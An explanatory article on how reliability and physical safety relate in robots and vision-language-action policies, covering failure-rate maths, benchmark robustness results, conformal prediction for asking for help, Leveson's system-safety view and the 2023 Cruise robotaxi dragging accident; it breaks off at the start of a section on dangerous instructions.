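# How reliability and physical safety relate in robots and other embodied AI

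## What reliability and physical safety mean for a robot

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. *Requirements and framework for embodied artificial intelligence systems* (2025), a recommendation from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, adds that such a system adapts to its surroundings on its own. Most of these systems have the same working parts, which *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) lists as perception (interpreting sensor data), planning (working out possible actions), control (executing the movement) and monitoring (detecting faults).

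A reliable robot does its job dependably, and a physically safe one does not injure people or damage its surroundings. These are different properties, although they are easy to confuse because a faulty robot is often dangerous. A robot can finish every task and still scald someone in the process, and a wheeled robot with a flat battery does no work but poses very little danger.

### A robot that carries a cup

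A household robot with wheels, two cameras and one arm with a gripper is standing in a kitchen when someone tells it to put a cup of tea on the shelf. A policy, the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next action, controls the arm. In many recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs a small motion. After the arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the VLA uses them with the same instruction to produce the next motion. This repeats until the cup is on the shelf or time runs out.

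A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or timeout. The success rate is the share of rollouts that reach the task's goal, however they reach it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIBERO and RoboCasa, two widely used sets of simulated tasks for robot policies, primarily check whether the robot met a goal condition before the timeout. A policy can therefore pass even if it tilts a cup of tea so far that it would spill.

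### Two meanings of reliability

For an engineer, reliability is a probability: the chance that a machine gives correct service without a failure from its start until time t, under stated conditions. Call it R(t). Suppose the machine has a constant failure rate λ, so that in any short interval dt a machine that still works fails with probability λ dt, whatever its age. Then R shrinks at the rate dR/dt = −λR, and since R(0) = 1, the solution is

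R(t) = exp(−λt).

The mean time between failures is 1/λ, if each repair makes the machine as good as new. Suppose the cup robot's hardware fails on average once per 1,000 hours of operation, so λ is 0.001 per hour. Its chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a failure is exp(−0.008), or 99.2%. Its chance of getting through 1,000 hours is only exp(−1), or 37%, so nearly two in three such robots fail before reaching the mean time between failures.

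If a robot needs every part to work, its failure rate is the sum of its parts' failure rates. For example, if the cameras, arm, gripper, base and computer each average 10,000 hours between failures and fail independently, a robot that needs all five averages 2,000 hours. This calculation assumes constant failure rates, which is a simplification because gears and batteries fail more often as they wear.

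A learned policy fails when it meets an input that it handles wrongly, such as a glass cup or a dim kitchen, rather than by wearing out, so the formula fits it badly. Machine-learning researchers therefore tend to use "reliability" to mean task success that repeats from one attempt to the next and holds up when conditions change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give formulas for both properties in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested software agents, not robots, but took their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. They score outcome consistency as (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, then average over tasks. Their robustness score is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones, capped at 1.

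Under the consistency formula, a cup robot that delivers the cup 95% of the time scores 0.81, one that delivers it half the time scores 0, and one that drops it every time scores a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want measures that do not depend on raw capability, and a robot that always fails is predictable. The engineering sense of reliability is stricter because it also requires the robot to work. A robot that always drops the cup gives no correct service, so it is not reliable in that sense. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework from SparkLab and several university groups, uses the stricter sense, defining reliability as the continuity and correctness of required service over time. A workable definition for robots combines the two traditions by treating reliability as the ability to keep delivering the specified function correctly,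 over time and under varied conditions.

The two traditions' calculations nearly agree when attempts are independent. A policy that fails one delivery in twenty has a 0.95²⁰ chance, about 36%, of completing twenty in a row, which is close to what the exponential formula gives with deliveries in place of hours. But a policy's failures tend to cluster. If all the failures involve glass cups, the 95% average understates the success rate in a household that owns only steel cups and overstates it in one that owns only glass cups.

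### What counts as internal

All of this is internal to the system in that an engineer can specify and test it without mentioning who else is in the kitchen. It consists mostly of five properties.

The first is accuracy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires perception to estimate the physical state that the task depends on, including where objects are, how they move and what touches what. Naming objects correctly is not enough, because a robot that recognises a cup but estimates its position three centimetres too far left will still knock it over. Robustness means keeping this accuracy when there is glare or steam, or when a handle is half hidden.

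A robot's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the grasps to which it assigns an 80% chance of holding do hold. Calibration helps only if some other part of the robot acts on the estimate, for instance by taking another look before closing the gripper when confidence is low.

A command to a robot can be correct but arrive too late. Accuracy scores do not measure timing, so it is easy to overlook. If the command to stop at a shelf's edge arrives 200 milliseconds late, an arm carrying a cup at half a metre per second moves another ten centimetres and pushes the cup into the shelf. The average delay is a poor guide to safety because one slow control cycle can cause a collision.

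Finally, hardware covers sensors, motors, brakes, power and the computer. Some hardware failures are gradual. For example, a joint sensor can drift by a fraction of a degree a week while every reading still looks plausible.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or surroundings. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable circumstances. When a robot carries a full cup of hot tea over a seated child's head, that is a hazard on every trip, even if no harm follows. A violation is an event in a rollout that breaks a stated safety requirement, whether or not it leads to harm. If the household's rule is "never carry hot drinks over people", every such trip contains a violation.

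Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Physical safety means keeping the risk to people, property and surroundings within an acceptable limit. That limit is seldom zero, and it varies by use. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* does not assume a common level of acceptable risk across robots and uses, which seems right because the field includes both toy arms and lorries.

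The same agent study calculates a safety score as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity, with severity set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A cup robot that nudges a jar (low) in 8 runs out of 100 would score 0.98, and so would one that burns someone (high) in 2 runs out of 100, though most families would care which one they had. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score on the ground that averaging hides rare and terrible events. The example suggests that the safety score can hide them too, and that anyone who uses such a score should also report the worst cases separately.

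Unlike the five internal properties, physical safety depends on the robot's surroundings. The same arm swing is harmless in an empty kitchen but dangerous with a toddler at the counter, even though the robot's policy and hardware haven't changed. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey of more than 500 works, takes the compatible view that safety emerges from the whole loop of perceiving, deciding and acting rather than from any single module.

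### The four outcomes of a rollout

Since reaching the goal and respecting the safety requirements are separate conditions, a rollout can end in four ways. Someone has to write down the requirements before rollouts can be sorted. Fan and colleagues use limits that suit the cup robot well. While carrying an object, the robot should not tilt it by more than 15 degrees, shift a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, or press on the furniture with more than 200 newtons.

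| Outcome | Cup on the shelf? | Any violation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | Yes | No | The robot carries the cup level and sets it down without touching anything else. |
| Unsafe success | Yes | Yes | The robot sets the cup down after tilting it by 40 degrees and splashing tea on the floor. |
| Safe failure | No | No | The robot cannot find a clear spot and holds the cup level until time runs out. |
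| Unsafe failure | No | Yes | The robot sweeps a jar off the shelf and then drops the cup. |

The success rate counts both safe and unsafe successes. The safety rate, the share of rollouts without a violation, counts both safe successes and safe failures. Together, the two rates do not show how often the robot succeeds safely, which is what its owner wants. Suppose the cup robot succeeds in 90% of rollouts and avoids violations in 80%. If every failed rollout also contains a violation, 80% of rollouts are safe successes and 10% are unsafe successes. If no failed rollout contains one, 70% are safe successes and 20% are unsafe successes. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator has to count the combinations of success and safety. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark for VLAs, does this with separate rates for safe success, unsafe success and unsafe failure.

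The rate of unsafe success also depends on the denominator. Fan and colleagues' "success-but-unsafe rate" divides unsafe successes by all rollouts. If 15% of the cup robot's rollouts are unsafe successes and it succeeds in 90% of rollouts, then one in six of its successes is unsafe. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much worse. Unsafe successes were common in simulated kitchens, where Fan and colleagues found a violation in more than a third of the successful rollouts of every policy they tested.

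"Safe" in this table means that the robot broke none of the listed requirements, but the list can forbid harmless actions or miss harmful ones. A tilt limit makes sense when the robot carries tea, but the robot has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack, so Fan and colleagues switch the limit off for that task. Their simulated scenes also contain no people or liquid. The 15-degree tilt limit is a proxy for spilling, which the simulator does not measure, and a robot could meet every requirement and still burn someone. Fan and colleagues state that their safety rate measures compliance with the requirements that apply to a task and does not certify physical safety.

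A robot that never moves has a safety rate of 100%, all of it safe failure.

### Where researchers draw the line

Most recent work separates reliability from safety, but in different ways. A NeurIPS 2025 workshop on embodied and safety-assured robots lists safety, reliability and predictable behaviour as parts of trustworthiness. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) also divides trustworthiness into three parts but leaves out reliability. Its parts are bounded physical risk, behaviour that people can anticipate, and expectations that match what the robot can do. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Embodied AI*, a survey from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and partner universities, Tan, Liu and colleagues name safety and trustworthiness side by side and trace the difficulties with both to robots' growing autonomy and physical capability.

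Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. They describe safety as bounded severity when failures occur. That description suits software agents better than the cup robot, whose most awkward case is the unsafe success, where the task did not fail. Their compliance metric does check every task for violations, including successful ones, so the problem is more with the definition than with the measurement. For robots, it seems cleaner to keep safety separate from reliability and ask how the two interact.

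*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* does roughly this. Its goal is "sustained safe success", meaning that the robot reliably completes its intended tasks while physical, semantic, procedural and operational risks stay within acceptable bounds. In the table, this corresponds to staying in the first row as the kitchen changes and the robot ages. The framework treats both task capability and safety as necessary, since high average success may conceal rare, severe failures, and a robot that refuses everything does no useful work. It includes reliability among the supporting properties that maintain safe success over time.

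Any claim to have reached that goal applies only to the particular robot, tasks and environment for which evidence was collected. A new gripper on the cup robot changes its reach, its weight and the pressure of its fingers, so the old evidence may no longer apply. The framework grades such claims from T0 to T5 but sets no universal thresholds for success or risk, so anyone designing a test for sustained safe success still has to choose specific thresholds.

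### Support, independence and conflict

Reliability and physical safety can relate in three ways, and the cup robot is an example of all three. They support each other when both depend on the same internal property. An accurate estimate of where the shelf ends lets the robot put the cup on it and keep its arm from hitting the person beside it. A brake that works every time protects both the crockery and the child.

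Reliability and physical safety are independent when one can change without the other. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an example from a simulated fetching task, in which a method that looks ahead before choosing an action raised the share of rollouts that succeeded safely from 27.91% to 30.23%, while overall task success stayed at 58.72%. The gain is modest and the comparison exploratory, but measuring only overall task success would have missed the difference.

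Reliability and physical safety conflict when improving one reduces the other. For example, the cup robot might halt whenever its confidence in a grasp falls below some threshold. With a low threshold, it will continue with some uncertain grasps and spill tea, while with a high one, it may stand in front of the shelf for hours, holding a cup it could have put down safely.

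## How internal faults turn into physical harm

A fault is a defect or error inside the robot, such as a worn brake or a wrong estimate of where a shelf ends. Its effects usually pass through several parts of the robot before they injure someone, and the fault can be caught at each part. Better reliability makes a robot safer because the robot has fewer faults and catches more of them before they cause injury.

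### One error, from the camera to the floor

The cup robot is about to put tea on a glossy shelf 1.2 metres above the floor when sunlight reflects off the shelf into one of its cameras. The glare washes out the shelf's front edge in the image. The robot could catch the problem at this point by checking for overexposed pixels, or by comparing the image with the second camera's if the glare doesn't reach both.

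If neither check exists, the robot estimates the position of the shelf's edge from a bad image and gets it wrong by five centimetres, making the shelf seem deeper than it is. Shelves rarely move, so software could detect the error by comparing this estimate with one from a minute earlier.

The planner then picks a spot that leaves one centimetre between the cup and the estimated edge. The cup's base is seven centimetres wide, so its centre is 4.5 centimetres behind the estimated edge and half a centimetre beyond the real one. A rule that kept hot drinks ten centimetres from any edge would have kept the cup on the surface even if no one detected the error.

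The motor commands move the arm to exactly the planned spot, so if that spot is wrong, the error is hard to catch at this step. A monitor that compares commanded with measured joint positions finds no discrepancy, and a speed limit doesn't prevent the robot from gently setting a cup down in the wrong place.

The robot's last chance to catch the error is when the cup touches the shelf. Only the back of the cup's base meets the shelf, so the shelf pushes up off-centre, and a force sensor in the wrist could detect the twist. The robot could also loosen its grip slowly and tighten it again if the cup tilts. After the gripper opens, the cup reaches the floor in about half a second and could burn anyone standing there.

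Errors can also stay hidden for much longer than this. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that handle objects over many steps and describes early mistakes that have no visible effect until a later contact exposes them. It sorts safety mechanisms by whether they act on the plan before the robot moves, on the policy as it generates actions, or on the movement during execution. Evidence is most limited for mechanisms that act on the policy. This matters for VLAs, which may not produce a separate shelf estimate or plan that a check could inspect. For a cup robot controlled by a VLA, checks are easiest to add to the camera images and to the proposed motion and contact forces.

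In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide an embodied system into four layers: physical hardware, operating system and messaging software, algorithms, and cloud services with their data. A loose camera mount, a delayed message or a bad calibration file from an online update could each produce the same five-centimetre error as the glare. Attacks can also cause such faults. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker's laser pulse and an accidental reflection can trigger the same failure of perception. They also note that physical motion can amplify a robot's error before anything corrects it, which does not happen with a chatbot's mistakes.

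### How small errors accumulate

A long task gives errors many chances. If a robot performs each step correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. At 95% per step, the figure is below 8%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, measured this kind of decline in simulated kitchens. In their system, a planner chose each subtask and a VLA carried it out. The VLA succeeded in 80% of single tasks. The whole system succeeded in 19 of 100 rollouts on 20 longer tasks, each of which chained 2 to 15 subtasks and required the robot to move between workspaces. If every subtask had succeeded independently 80% of the time, the average success rate would have been 41%.

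The 41% figure leaves out the planner's mistakes, which account for part of the gap. Another part comes from small errors in one step that make the next step much harder. For example, a robot can drive to the right counter but stop at an angle from which its arm can't reach the cup. In *WatchAct* (2026), the VLA π0.5 was given a correct plan, but on some tasks its arm finished one step in a position from which the next step failed. A robot can also lose track of what it has done. In a rollout from *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the model put a can in a basket, went back to that finished subtask, later drifted towards an unrelated shoe, and never lifted the basket.

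Dependence between errors can also raise the share of rollouts that finish cleanly. Suppose 98% of a robot's rollouts are flawless, while in the other 2% a fogged camera makes half of all steps go wrong. The robot still gets 99% of steps right on average, but about 98% of rollouts finish cleanly, instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent. The faulty rollouts contain about 25 errors each if the robot keeps going, which is probably worse for anyone nearby than the same number of errors spread over many rollouts.

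Recovery changes the sum too. If the robot makes an error with probability 1 − p at each step and then notices and repairs it with probability r, its effective success rate per step is

p + (1 − p)r.

With p at 99%, raising r from zero to 50% increases the chance of completing 50 steps from 60% to 78%. Raising r to 90% increases it to 95%. The improvement comes from the robot catching more of its mistakes, since p stays the same.

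Wang and colleagues raised success rates without changing the VLA. They added example plans, a visual memory of the task so far, a check on whether the robot had parked within reach, and small corrections to the gripper's position. Success rose from 19% to 47%, and from 18% to 49% on new scenes. On a real two-armed robot, it rose from 5 to 13 out of 20 trials. The parking check had the clearest individual effect, and the evidence for each of the other additions is weaker.

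Recovery improves task success more than safety, because a robot can retry a missed grasp but cannot undo a burn. Suppose that for the earlier robot with 50 steps and a 1% error rate, one error in twenty hurts someone or breaks something, whether or not the task can continue. Without recovery, the chance of at least one harmful error per rollout is about 2.0%. With 90% recovery, task success rises from 60% to 95%, but the chance of harm also rises, to about 2.4%, because rollouts that would have ended early continue and give the robot more chances to do damage. To reduce the harm, the robot has to catch errors before contact.

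The kitchen results suggest that fixing early faults can move failures to a stage where they are more dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced each failed rollout to its earliest unrepaired error. They attributed 43 of the original system's 81 failures to handling objects and the rest to planning or positioning. The improved system failed only 53 times, but 47 of those failures involved handling, mainly misplaced objects, drops and collisions. Twelve rollouts that had failed in planning or positioning now reached the handling stage and failed there. The study did not measure harm, and it cannot show whether the robot handled objects any worse than before.

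Most faults do not cause physical harm. *DROM* (2026), which uses a language model to choose a robot's sequence of skills, attributes failures in 16.8% of rollouts to a wrong sequence and only 2.8% to collisions. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), the most common of the 63 failures in 800 rollouts was the model declaring the task finished too soon, which happened 25 times. This error may only leave a cup on the counter, but it is dangerous if the robot's next move is to open its gripper.

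### How current policies cope with changed conditions

The calculations above take the error rate as given, but it depends heavily on how closely the kitchen resembles the training data. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks after changing one of seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the policies.

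| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting position | Wording | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |

On unchanged tasks, the first three policies perform almost identically. When the camera view changes, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds more than half the time, while UniVLA almost never does. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. Some are, but a few double the camera's distance or swing it tens of degrees around the scene. A household robot with cameras mounted on its body would seldom meet a shift that large, although a knock could easily tilt a camera by a few degrees.

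A second camera on the wrist helped a lot. After camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7%, while a version without a wrist camera scored 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts.

To find out why rewording caused only moderate losses, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. On one group of tasks, its success rate barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Several policies also coped well with extra clutter but failed when the target object was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that these policies had partly memorised positions, and *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly attributes scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation.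 For the cup robot, this fault is worse than clumsiness, because a policy that ignores words may pick up the hot cup when someone says "take the cold cup, not the hot one", even if it handles objects well.

Policies that do depend on the instruction can be sensitive to its phrasing. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found that rewording instructions lowered the original OpenVLA's performance by 38 percentage points. Combining the actions it proposed for several paraphrases did not reverse the drop, but training on paraphrases removed most of it without making the policy rely less on the instruction. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) reports that a policy given a synonym may still choose the right object but fail to finish the task, which matters for safety because the robot may be holding the object when it fails.

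Real kitchens change in several ways at once. If glare alone leaves a policy with 80% of its usual successes and a tilted camera alone leaves it with 60%, both together would leave it with 48% if the two effects were independent. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes with OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found fewer successes than independent effects would produce. Testing each change separately therefore overestimates how often a robot will succeed when changes occur together.

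*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test beyond the robot's surroundings to its internal signals. It ran seven newer or improved VLAs through 93,800 rollouts, with 22 disturbances at three levels of severity. Success rates were 79% to 97% without disturbance and 40% to 63% with it. Covering part of the camera image reduced success the most, to an average of 33% of the undisturbed rate. Errors in the reported position of the gripper reduced it to 39%. These errors were typically 1 to 5 centimetres and 5 to 15 degrees, so the mildest were smaller than the shelf error in the example above.

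The same tests support the point that a correct command can arrive too late. Policies kept 48% of their undisturbed success rate when commands were delayed by one to five control steps, and 70% when 5% to 20% of commands were replaced with no movement. Every policy coped better with missing commands than with late ones at the tested levels. This is likely because a late command is based on an image of a scene that has since changed, whereas after a missing command the robot takes a new image.

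Policies have improved since the first of these tests. In 2025, the best of the ten policies Fei and colleagues tested scored about 70% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. Its policy scored 96.2% when only the arm's starting position changed, but large shifts in viewpoint and layout remain difficult for it. Training on varied scenes explains part of these gains. When Fei and colleagues trained one policy on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate after camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but it succeeded only 30.3% of the time when the arm's starting position changed.

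Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, but the problem also occurs on real robots. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a real arm with cameras in positions absent from its training data. A policy with standard training took headphones off a stand in 5 of 30 attempts, and one trained to produce the same action from different views did so in 14 of 30. With familiar camera positions, the two policies were almost equal across three tasks, at 80 and 79 successes out of 90.

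These robustness tests don't count injuries or spills, so an arm that freezes and an arm that sweeps a jar off the shelf both score zero. The results show that faults become common when conditions change, and in benchmarks that do record violations, failed rollouts tend to have more of them. But Kim and colleagues are right to accept reliability and robustness as evidence of safety only when someone has linked them to a specific hazard. For the cup robot, that would mean measuring how often a tilted camera leads to spilled tea.

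### Calibrated confidence and asking for help

A fragile policy would be less dangerous if the robot could detect situations it can't handle. One way to do this is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options that probably contains the right one. The robot acts if the set contains only one option and asks for help if it contains several.

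The method needs a calibration set of N example situations in which people have marked the correct option. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The designer picks an acceptable error rate ε and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

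With 99 examples and ε at 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 15%. Suppose someone says "put the tea on the shelf" in a kitchen with two shelves, and the model gives 55% to the upper shelf, 38% to the lower one and 7% to the counter. The robot keeps both shelves, so it asks which one. If the upper shelf had received 90%, it would have been the only option left, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

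The set is guaranteed to contain the correct option at least 90% of the time if the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model's own probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets and more questions.

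In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues applied this idea to robots with KnowNo, a system that used a language model to choose between written plans. They assumed that the robot could carry out whichever plan the model chose. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy drop that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026). Their robot samples several possible motions from its policy, uses a learned model to predict how each would turn out, and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction. If "none of the above" is the only option left in the set, the robot asks a person to correct the movement and later learns from the correction. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement on ambiguous instructions over methods that don't calibrate the model's choices.

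A 90% guarantee at each choice would shrink over a long task, just as 99% per step does, and later choices depend on earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option along the way, so that the 90% guarantee covers the full sequence of choices. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that search unfamiliar buildings for an object, where the prediction sets determine which way the robot goes next.

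These guarantees hold only on average, over situations like those in the calibration set. A robot calibrated in bright kitchens has no guarantee at dusk, when the robustness tests suggest it most needs one. Strict guarantees also require many calibration examples. With fewer than 999, the method can reach 99.9% only by keeping every option in the set, and even 99.9% would allow one wrong choice in a thousand tasks.

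More importantly, the guarantee covers only whether the choice is correct, which in these systems means that it matches what the person asked for. If a toddler is under the upper shelf, the upper shelf can still be the correct answer, and a robot that is confident in that answer will reach over the child without asking. The people who label the examples could mark such choices as wrong, which would extend the guarantee to the hazards they thought of. But the guarantee would still treat a choice that leads to a scald the same as one that leads to a misplaced spoon. It also doesn't cover what happens after the choice, such as the gripper slipping or the outcome differing from the prediction.

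### Where better reliability stops helping

More accurate perception, recovery before contact and well-timed questions work by preventing a fault or stopping it before it harms someone, so they can only prevent harm that begins with a fault.

Suppose a manufacturer investigates 100 injuries involving its cup robots and traces 60 to faults such as glare, late commands or misheard instructions. A perfectly reliable robot would have prevented at most those 60, because in the other 40 the cameras, the policy and the motors all worked as specified.

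## How a robot that works as specified can still cause harm

Engineers encountered injuries like the other 40 long before robots used learned policies. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) describes how American engineers developed the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s. Each engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own component or subsystem, but nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole missile. The discipline of system safety grew out of defence and space projects like these.

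### Leveson's argument

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers can make each part reliable without making the system safe. She defines a component failure as the component not performing its intended function, which is set by its specified requirements. A component that meets a dangerous requirement has therefore not failed, and making it more reliable only makes it meet that requirement more often.

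One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed during its descent to Mars. Its landing legs produced brief spurious signals when they unfolded, which was expected. The software engineers had assumed that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other. She calls this a component interaction accident.

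The cup robot could scald someone in a similar way. Suppose its gripper is specified to open when the wrist sensor registers an upward push of 5 newtons, because a shelf pushes up on a cup that rests on it. If a child reaches up and pushes that hard on the bottom of the cup, the gripper opens and the tea lands on the child. A more reliable sensor would not prevent this, because the sensor measured the push correctly and the gripper opened on time.

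Leveson also rejects the idea that a whole system must be safe if it is reliable. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. The plant's requirements come from its mission, which is to make chemicals. Avoiding harm to people nearby is a constraint on how it may do so. The cup robot breaks this kind of constraint when it delivers tea by carrying it over a child's head.

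A system can also be safe without being reliable. Operators who ignore a prescribed procedure are unreliable by Leveson's definition, but some have prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant followed their training, and Leveson counts this among the causes of the accident.

### Hazards without a failure

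The car industry's standard for hazards of this kind is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". Its 2019 predecessor also covered foreseeable misuse, but left faults to a separate series of standards, ISO 26262. ISO considers a vehicle acceptably safe only if it is free of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies.

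An insufficiency can lie in the specification or in performance. The gripper that opens at 5 newtons has an insufficient specification because its designers asked for the wrong behaviour. A camera that works as built but cannot pick out a shelf's edge in glare has a performance insufficiency.

ISO 21448 uses "fault" more narrowly than everyday speech, where the word covers a wrong estimate as well as a broken part. Under the standard, the cup robot's five-centimetre error from glare would be an insufficiency, because nothing broke. After an accident that began with a serious error by the robot, a manufacturer can therefore truthfully report that it found no fault.

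### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical causes, and published its analysis with large parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that analysis with a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

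The taxi and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into the crosswalk against her signal. The taxi's software predicted that she would clear its lane in time. The taxi kept accelerating while she was in the lane, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph.

She did clear the lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan. The taxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its planning software considered only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her in front of the taxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

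The taxi began sending braking commands a quarter of a second before impact and struck her at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that a command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided contact. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because reacting to the Nissan would have given the taxi about two more seconds. Koopman concludes that the taxi had time to stop.

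The taxi came to a halt 1.78 seconds after impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. Its software had classified the impact as a side collision. Just before contact, the laser sensors could detect little of the woman except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software relied on that poor tracking to locate her. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over out of traffic after a side collision and reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this is only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

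The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which would have been an acceptable place to stop, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. The taxi drove on, looking for a better place, at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

The taxi could have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet. It stopped early because the woman's body was resisting its motion and one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. That mismatch put the taxi into a "degraded state", which Cruise's safety documents define as the presence of one or more failures. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the taxi's programmed response to a malfunction shortened the dragging.

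### What failed and what worked as designed

| Part of the system | What happened | Did it work as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, brakes and computers | Exponent found no hardware failure that could have contributed. | Yes |
| Collision detection | It placed a frontal impact on the side of the car. | It ran without an identified software fault but gave the wrong answer. |
| Map | It mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. | No |
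| Pull-over | The taxi moved off after what its software took for a side collision. | Yes |
| Stop after 20 feet | Mismatched wheel speeds triggered it. | Yes, though no part had failed |

This is a less clear-cut example than the Mars Polar Lander, because the software located the impact incorrectly and the map was wrong. If either had been right, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was and not dragged the woman, so more reliable perception or mapping would probably have prevented that harm.

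But a safer design would have spared her the dragging even with both errors. When choosing how to respond to a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, yet it still let the taxi drive on. It would have allowed the same after an actual side collision. Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), notes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have avoided the dragging. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

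Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road so quickly. This is conjecture, but it fits Leveson's distinction between requirements and constraints, since getting out of the way was a requirement and nobody had made the woman's position a constraint on it.

Five weeks after the accident, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a defect in their driving software. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing summary from the American vehicle-safety regulator, Cruise said the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. Exponent had looked for software faults and found none. Both findings can be correct, because Exponent checked the software against its design, while the recall concerned whether the design itself was safe.

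### Competent policies and dangerous instructions

The closest thing a learned policy has to a specification is the goal its designers train and test it on, because nobody writes out its behaviour line by line. That goal can leave out most of what matters for safety.

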